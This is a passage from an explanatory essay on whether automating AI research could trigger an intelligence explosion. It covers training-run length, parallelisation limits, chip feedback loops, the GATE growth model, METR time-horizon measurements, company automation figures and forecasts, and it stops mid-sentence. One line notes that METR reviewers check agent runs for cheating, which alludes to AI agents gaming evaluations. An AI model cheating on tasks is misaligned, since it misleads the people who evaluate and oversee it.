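A simple calculation shows why there is a best length. Suppose software efficiency grows as e^(gt), and a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. A run of length T has to start that much earlier, with older methods. Its effective compute is then proportional to

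T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. At Tadepalli's average rate of 0.92 log points a year, the best length is about 13 months. Cheaper chips and growing budgets also reward a company for starting later, so they shorten it further.

If software progress accelerated, the best length for a training run would fall. Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold speed-up ends with software efficiency doubling about every two weeks, and at that rate the best length is about three weeks. A three-week run uses roughly a quarter of the compute of a three-month run on the same chips, but software progress would make up that difference in four weeks. Long training runs would therefore be less of an obstacle than they appear, provided researchers could test new methods equally quickly. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far such delays would limit progress.

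### How many researchers can work at once?

The standard growth equation allows any amount of progress in any length of time, however short, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

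Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds a limit that he calls parallelisation technology, meaning whatever allows people or AIs to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages a team of AI agents is one example. Effective research is the smaller of two amounts, the research that the available workers and equipment could supply and the research that can usefully go on at once. If a company has 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only a million, running another 20 million adds nothing until it can coordinate more.

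What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as R, the standard result holds, and r decides whether there is an explosion.
- If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

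An r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but it is no longer enough.

He describes two reasons why AI research can't all happen at once. One is that many computations have to wait for earlier ones. In a training run, each change to the weights builds on the previous one. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. A company also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

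The other reason is that researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI copies should find this much easier than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in P when AI copies take over the research. But copies of one model share the same blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together might have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. AI researchers are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers should eventually be able to make them more varied than humans.

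Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He believes that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than difficulty in coordinating them. That history is little guide to a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years, and hardly anyone has studied how P behaves.

He proposes a test in which increasingly large groups of AI agents try to make NanoGPT's training more efficient in a fixed amount of time. Researchers could find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then measure how much better coordination tools shift that point. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The test would reveal more about coordination than about delays from waiting for experiments, because experiments on a model as small as NanoGPT finish far sooner than those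 on a frontier model.

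## What changes when AI also speeds up chip design and production?

The case for a compute bottleneck assumes a fixed stock of chips. That is reasonable for the first months after AI takes over AI research, but over several years companies will buy more chips, and AI could help design and make them.

The supply is growing quickly even without that help. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Tom Davidson and three economists, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Chan and colleagues calculated that automated research might become ten times faster in about 17 months. At the recent pace, the stock of chips would grow 5.4-fold in that time. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 and labour and compute have equal weights, unlimited AI labour can only double research on a fixed stock of chips. With 5.4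 times the chips, the ceiling rises to 10.8 times the starting level. (The gain is smaller if the company uses the new chips for larger training runs and its experiments have to grow to match.)

But this growth comes from people investing more money, so it is not yet a feedback loop. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed because AI is unlikely to affect the supply within the short time a software explosion would take. A chip loop needs AI itself to make chips better, cheaper or more plentiful.

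### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

In 2025, researchers at Forethought distinguished three feedback loops in AI development, which differ mainly in how long each turn takes.

| Loop | What AI improves | What each turn has to wait for | What finally limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Experiments and training runs | The best software the chips could run |
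| Chip technology | Computing per dollar and per watt | Design, testing and manufacture of new chips | The energy each calculation needs |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Construction of factories, machines and power supplies | Available energy and materials |

A software intelligence explosion uses only the first loop. The Forethought researchers call an explosion driven by better software and better chip designs an AI-technology intelligence explosion, and one that also includes chip production a full-stack intelligence explosion. Each wider kind starts more slowly but can grow more before reaching its limits. They estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude across all three loops, whereas Davidson and Houlden allowed 6 to 16 for software alone. These figures are guesses about physical limits far beyond what engineers have achieved.

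Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, while hardware gains typically take years of manufacturing and construction. Hardware gains also spread more slowly because a better chip design benefits only newly bought chips, whereas better software also benefits the ones a company already owns. Suppose a company increases its number of chips by half. If the new chips are twice as good, its computing power rises from 1 to 2. If software efficiency doubles instead, its effective compute rises from 1 to 3.

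### Why the loops add up

A software loop that would fade without better chips can keep going if chips also improve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models when this happens. In the model, several areas of research each raise productivity in the others, and economic output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

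A simplified version with the same ingredients shows how the feedbacks combine. The amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency, on computing per dollar and on how much people spend on chips, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose AI labour grows by 10 per cent in a year. AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else. Let the returns to research effort, r, be 0.8 for software, too low for a software explosion, and 5 for hardware, as in Davidson's 2023 model. For technology in the rest of the economy, let r be about a third, and let workers receive half of all income. Over the long run, the 10 per cent growth then feeds back in four ways:

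- Software research effort grows by 10 per cent, so software efficiency grows by 0.8 × 10, or 8 per cent.
- Hardware research effort grows by 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, so computing per dollar grows by 5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent.
- AI workers producing goods and services add 0.5 per cent to output, and spending on chips rises with it.
- Better technology in the rest of the economy adds about 0.3 per cent to output, once people have invested in the equipment to go with it.

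The total is 11.3 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent at the start, so growth accelerates. Software alone would have returned only 8 per cent and slowed down. In general, growth accelerates if

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/a + f_Y > 1

where each f is the share of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware research, other research and the production of goods and services, and a is labour's share of income.

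If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere and r for software is 1, the left-hand side is about 7.7f, so growth becomes explosive once f passes 13 per cent. Davidson and colleagues also get 13 per cent when they calibrate their model with published estimates of the returns to research. The economy's steady growth rate already doubles at 8 per cent automation.

Hardware research matters most because its past returns have been so high. In the simplified version, automating a given share of hardware research tasks contributes five times as much to the feedback loop as automating the same share of tasks in producing goods and services. In the column, the ratio is about ten. Both figures depend on chip research continuing to yield the returns it did over decades of rapid improvement, which becomes less likely as chips approach physical limits.

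Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold might still take many decades to reach the point where the equations give infinite output. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, an economy with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere reaches that point within six years. As with the growth equation for software, growth would run into some limit before output became infinite.

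The 13 per cent threshold also rests on a generous assumption about work that only humans can do. The calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so this work puts no ceiling on output. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in a 2026 paper that the column cites, argue that the remaining human tasks would gradually slow growth. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In that case, 13 per cent automation is no longer sufficient, and the outcome depends on how fast AI takes over tasks, which nobody has measured across the economy.

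### The GATE model

Epoch AI built a model of the whole economy in which human tasks do hold output back. *GATE* (2025) describes it (the name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). It runs in a circle:

1. People invest in chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so a dollar buys roughly 10^18 FLOP a year. Hardware research raises that number and software research makes each FLOP do more. If both double, effective compute costs a quarter as much.
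2. Effective compute goes partly into training, which determines which tasks AI can do, and partly into inference, which determines how many AI workers can do them. As in Davidson's model, longer thinking can replace some training. In one example, 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect as ten times as much training.
3. AI workers, human workers and equipment produce the world's output. People consume some of it and invest the rest, and the circle begins again.

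Several of the model's assumptions slow growth. Hardware and software efficiency both have upper limits, chips wear out quickly, and very large purchases cost more per chip because suppliers can't expand immediately. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, slightly below Davidson's 0.67.

According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output can grow by more than 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth accelerated so long before full automation.

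The formula for combining tasks in Davidson's 2023 model helps explain how an economy can grow very fast even though human tasks limit output at every stage. With GATE's default parameter value, unlimited AI labour on 30 per cent of tasks raises total useful labour about 2.5-fold, if people move to the remaining tasks. The increase is 5.8-fold at 50 per cent and 21-fold at 70 per cent, so an economy that goes from 30 to 70 per cent within several years grows very fast.

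Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions to the model to slow growth: companies ignore most of the benefits their research brings to others, investors are unsure how much AI could ever automate, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to new ones. With all three, growth in the model still became explosive around full automation. When AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, output grew by 12 per cent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak in the twentieth century.

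GATE's least believable result is that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest plans at the time, came to $500 billion. The argument for the larger figure is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so achieving full automation even a year sooner would be worth an enormous sum. But the model assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit and, in the default version, knows exactly what the money will achieve. Accounting for investors' uncertainty and for benefits that go to others lowers the figure only to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they do not know what explains the rest of the gap. They think the world may be investing too little, but that the model may also be wrong in ways investors can see.

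The GATE paper calls its model's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to come true and asks readers to take only qualitative lessons from the model. GATE leaves out training data, the robots needed for manual work, the time businesses take to adopt new technology, and new tasks that might replace old ones. These omissions could make its growth forecasts too high, but other simplifications could make them too low. The model has no technological progress outside AI, and its software efficiency can't rise by several orders of magnitude in a year unless the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000 per cent. GATE therefore gives a rough picture of what might happen if a software explosion failed and only the slower loops remained.

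### Factories, machines and electricity

Long delays slow a feedback loop more than small gains do. Suppose each round of factory building takes three years and triples chip output. Output then grows by 44 per cent a year, while a software loop that gains only 5 per cent a month grows by 80 per cent a year. For chip production to catch up, AI would have to shorten the rounds, but most of the work is in putting up the building, installing the machines and getting them to work reliably. The most advanced factories also depend on a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, for the lithography machines that print circuits on chips. Building factories faster would help little unless ASML could make more of these machines.

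The chip technology loop avoids part of this delay because existing factories can often make better-designed chips. AI can do much of the design work, but a manufacturer still has to produce and test the chip, and data centres have to install it.

Electricity is another constraint. A tenth of *GATE*'s $25 trillion would buy 83 million H100s at $30,000 each, about 49 times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw up to 58 gigawatts, about the output of 58 large nuclear reactors, and cooling would add to that. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same computing power. But companies would still need power stations, transmission lines and data centres on a scale that takes years to build. *GATE* points out that large installations already cost far more than their chips.

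The seven-month doubling time shows that supply can respond to a great deal of money, but it doesn't show that these delays hardly matter. Part of the increase has come from better chips and from factories giving AI a larger share of their output. As that share grows, further growth depends more on new factories. If the doubling time lengthened to two years, the stock of chips would still grow about 5.7-fold in five years, which is slow compared with a software explosion but fast by the standards of almost any other industry.

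### What remains of the compute objection

Someone who thinks a shortage of compute would stop a software explosion can still expect a wider one that includes chip design and production. If research needs chips and labour in nearly fixed proportions, it can grow only as fast as the stock of chips, however abundant AI labour is. Research would then accelerate if AI sped up chip design and construction. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly suggests that feedback loops beyond algorithms could transform society within 5 to 20 years, even without superintelligence, whereas a software explosion might take a few months.

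A software explosion could happen inside one company before outsiders noticed. A full-stack explosion would take longer and need factories, power stations and suppliers in many countries, so governments and competitors would see it coming and could speed it up, copy it or obstruct it.

Limited compute alone is a weak reason to rule out every kind of explosion, because a sceptic would also have to explain why chips could not become better or more plentiful. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Potlogea and Ho cite as a leading sceptic, expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years. Work that still needs people is a stronger reason for doubt, since it could slow all three loops. It may slow chip production more than software, because building a factory needs robots or people. Potlogea and Ho think the evidence does not justify great confidence on either side. They consider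 it overconfident to put the chance that world output will grow by more than 30 per cent a year at any point this century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent.

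## How much AI research is automated, and has progress sped up?

AI companies already hand much of their research to AI systems, so measurements can now replace some of the guesses in these models. But the share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up AI progress. An AI could write nearly all of a company's code while the company still waited just as long for its experiments.

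### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI can do without help is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR sets out the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
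2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

If t is the length of a task and h the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1, the chance of success reaches 80 per cent only on tasks a quarter as long, since 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

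The horizon measures task difficulty, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The change made recent progress look faster:

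| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Extrapolations of the trend therefore depend heavily on the choice of period and tasks. In the same update, METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised set of tasks and random variation between runs, and less to new testing software.

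METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were much more sensitive to these errors, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

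The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was under four minutes, near the bottom of this range, and by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, above it. Some of the fast growth in horizons since 2023 may come from crossing this easier range.

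### From test tasks to research

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Real work often has no clear measure of success. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced colleague would need less time.

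For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, although they kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

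These failures matter because choosing what to test and interpreting the results are central to research, but they do not show that AI is incapable of either. Chan and colleagues cite an AI system that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and another that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But they also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

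AI agents have a much shorter time horizon on companies' own work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's trend implies for similar models. The benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the horizon on real work also doubled every 131 days, OpenAI's would be about 22 months behind the benchmark-based figure. Naam argues that OpenAI's horizon has grown more slowly than that, so the lag may be increasing. The comparison is rough because Naam infers the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability instead of measuring them, but METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest that the horizon is shorter on real work.

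### What the companies count

Each company publishes different figures about its use of AI:

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80 per cent | Share of approved code that AI wrote |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26 per cent | Share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work in the research organisation |
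| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46 per cent | Share of research tasks, each worth two to four hours of human work, that agents completed unaided |

All four have risen quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, and that it did 1 per cent of the R&D work with high-level supervision in March 2026. OpenAI's 46 per cent was double its figure for March.

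Anthropic's two figures differ so much because writing code is only part of research, and AI can write code under close direction. The 26 per cent figure is closer to what people usually mean by automation. But it does not mean that people have 26 per cent less to do, since they may use the time they save to start more projects.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its agents began working more total hours than its human researchers only in June. An hour of an agent's running time may produce far more or far less than an hour of human work. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. They did much more coding, technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight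 hours.

OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) highlights how much results differed between kinds of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The average also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, the average overstates how much of all research AI could do. It could also stay flat as AI improves if researchers start delegating harder tasks.

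### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 20 working days. The researcher spends 8 days writing code and 5 deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and waits 7 days for the experiment to run. An AI then takes over all the coding and does it ten times as fast. The project now takes

0.8 + 5 + 7 = 12.8 days

so it finishes about 1.6 times as fast, even though AI writes 100 per cent of the code. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 12 days.

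The gain shrinks further if some of the code is unusable. SWE-bench tests AI on real problems from open-source software and counts a solution as correct if it passes automatic checks. Maintainers of such software rejected about half of the passing solutions for poor quality or for ignoring a project's conventions, according to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If the researcher in the example has to rewrite half of the code by hand, coding takes 4.8 days, the project takes 16.8 and the speed-up is only 1.2-fold. (Anthropic's 80 per cent counts only approved code, so it already leaves out work that reviewers turned down.)

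AI as a whole speeds up even less, because some progress comes from larger training runs. If software supplies 46 per cent of progress, as in Tadepalli's estimate from time horizons, and advances 1.19 times as fast while compute grows as before, total progress is

0.46 × 1.19 + 0.54 = 1.09

times as fast as before.

Researchers can get more done by starting another project while an experiment runs. If all the AI's code is usable, each project takes 5.8 days of the researcher's time instead of 13, so the researcher can run more than twice as many projects. But that requires chips for more than twice as many experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in 2026, and the company points out that its supply of compute also grew a lot.

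The amount of code a company produces is a poor guide to how much its research has sped up. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered a case where each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If that work took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. A larger increase would mean that researchers were doing less other work per line, or that the extra code was worth less.

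Kwa's analysis, which METR (2026) also published, suggests several reasons the extra code might be worth less. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job. It may also speed people up more than 20-fold on minor programs that nobody would otherwise have written and that are worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value in a survey of people who use AI tools. Someone who spends the day on tasks that AI does well may work much faster while producing little more that the team wanted.

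### The evidence from Anthropic

Measuring the speed-up requires data that companies rarely share. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff study its internal records and interview about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

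Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

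The estimate also depends on which models go into it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's result as 1.4 for all developers' models together. METR thought the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, observes that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump in ability at the Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

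Faster progress need not come from automated research, since a new training method can speed up progress whoever invents it. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI ability that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but thought other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about the figure.

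Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it only weakly supports the figure of two.

### How much faster the researchers must be

In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

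Software has to speed up by more than a factor of two, because the growth of training compute does not speed up. If software's share of progress was s, doubling the total requires software to advance

(2 − (1 − s)) / s = 1 + 1/s

times as fast. With s at 46 per cent, the factor is about 3.2. Cotra uses 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

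If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, research is proportional to the square root of labour, so a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the necessary increase is about tenfold.

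Kwa had earlier guessed that speeding up researchers 3.5-fold would roughly double a company's overall R&D, which roughly fits the square rule. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because it also accounts for training compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

The match between Cotra's tenfold figure and the employees' 12-fold estimate is weaker support than it appears. Staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and people may judge their speed by the tasks where AI helps most. The tenfold figure is also calculated from what a doubling of progress would require, so it can't confirm that progress has doubled.

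If AI did double the pace of progress, that would count against the stronger claims about a compute bottleneck. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited AI labour can at most double research, so total progress would be at most about 1.5 times as fast (0.46 × 2 + 0.54). METR's central estimate is above that limit, although the low end of its range is well below it. AI could also have eased the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

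### The threshold for an explosion

A speed-up alone is not an intelligence explosion. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving their productivity, progress would jump, then slow as ideas became harder to find. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much more research AI makes possible each time it improves.

The growth equation gives this condition a number. The growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is the amount of research. With fixed numbers of people and chips, the rate rises only if each doubling of A multiplies R by more than

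2^(β/λ) = 2^(1/r)

Under full automation, R doubles whenever A does, so r must be above 1. The same test works for partial automation. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, each doubling of efficiency must increase research by at least 44 per cent. If r is 1.26, their estimate for computer vision, the required increase is about 73 per cent. If r is 0.8, research must grow 2.4-fold, which AI could achieve for a while if it was also taking over new tasks.

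Chan and colleagues draw on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it with newer systems. That paper appeared in July 2026, before METR's assessment. The assessment doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the company's compute and staff were both growing during the period METR studied, and a doubling of the pace could depend partly on that growth.

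The figures companies now publish are of little use for this test. A company's share of AI-written code can rise towards 100 per cent, but it doesn't measure how much research each improvement adds. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on AI's share of research contributions and on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. They also ask how companies divide research spending among people, experimental compute and inference compute for AI researchers. Analysts could use that breakdown to estimate the returns to each input instead of assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

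### What forecasters make of it

Simple extrapolation gives very early dates for the automation of AI research. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended Anthropic's figures on automated R&D and calculated that Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

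Extrapolating a share this way assumes the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It says overall progress will probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks give some support to that view.

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply on November 10, 2026. All the forecasters behind the update now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

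Ege Erdil, who helped make some of the earlier estimates of returns to research, expects a much longer wait. In a debate published on November 27, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The disagreement is more about whether the speed-up will compound than about how large it is now. Suppose full automation is 14 years away at the old pace. If progress stays at twice that pace, full automation will take seven years. If progress runs at twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it will take three years, because 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only the first of those years.

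## Could a different kind of AI bring self-rewriting back?

The models and forecasts of automated AI research are mostly based on the assumption that AI will keep advancing through larger and more refined versions of today's deep-learning systems. If someone found a method that needed a thousandth of the compute, limits on chips and experiments would matter much less. An AI that ran on a few chips could also test changes to itself with little compute, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

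### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Yudkowsky attacked this assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and forecasters from 1988 onwards. His main target was Cotra's Bio Anchors. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which anyone can plot on a graph
- how much people know about building minds, which nobody can measure well
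- how much computing power AGI needs at each level of that knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

If H(t) is the hardware available at time t, K(t) is the state of knowledge and N(K) is the hardware that AGI needs given that knowledge, AGI becomes possible when

H(t) ≥ N(K(t))

Forecasters have a graph only for H. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow at once. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but nobody knew how to give them human-level intelligence.

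Later forecasters based their estimates on the computation used by evolution, about 10^43 operations, or the computation needed to train a brain-sized network, rather than the computation of one brain. Yudkowsky thinks they repeated Moravec's mistake. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects brains and chips to differ just as much in how they use computation.

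Cotra had accounted for better algorithms by assuming that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that new methods do more than speed up old ones. He calculated that, at Cotra's rate, a network built with pre-2017 methods should match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, and that 2006 methods should produce a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, although researchers in 2006 could barely train deep networks. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed 77-fold, far more than the twofold saving implied by Cotra's rate, which supports Yudkowsky on language models.

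This objection does not show that AGI will come early. The forecasters in the dialogue answer that a calculation based on known methods gives at least a rough upper limit on the compute needed, since better methods can only reduce it. Yudkowsky replies that the known methods might not work at any scale. The forecasters point out that he then can't also call their estimate predictably too high. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this, and separates his claim that we can learn very little about the date from biology from his belief that Cotra's dates were too late.

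Yudkowsky also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up without other changes, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since far surpassed GPT-4, but developers also added new kinds of training, so his exact prediction is untested. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was right about scaling and that most challenges to her assumptions failed, but that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Yudkowsky's case against estimating a date from biology has held up better than his doubts about scaling.

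### Byrnes's brain-like AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain already uses a method that needs far less compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered.

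He thinks large language models lack this core. They get almost all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but limits how capable they can become. He doubts they will ever be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. It would be unimpressive for a long time, but an algorithm able to reach human understanding could then go well beyond it with little extra work. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

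Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At the chip prices and speeds assumed earlier for a $13.5 million training run, that would cost about $45,000. He expects that getting from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence will take zero to two years and zero to 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

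To explain the difference, Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

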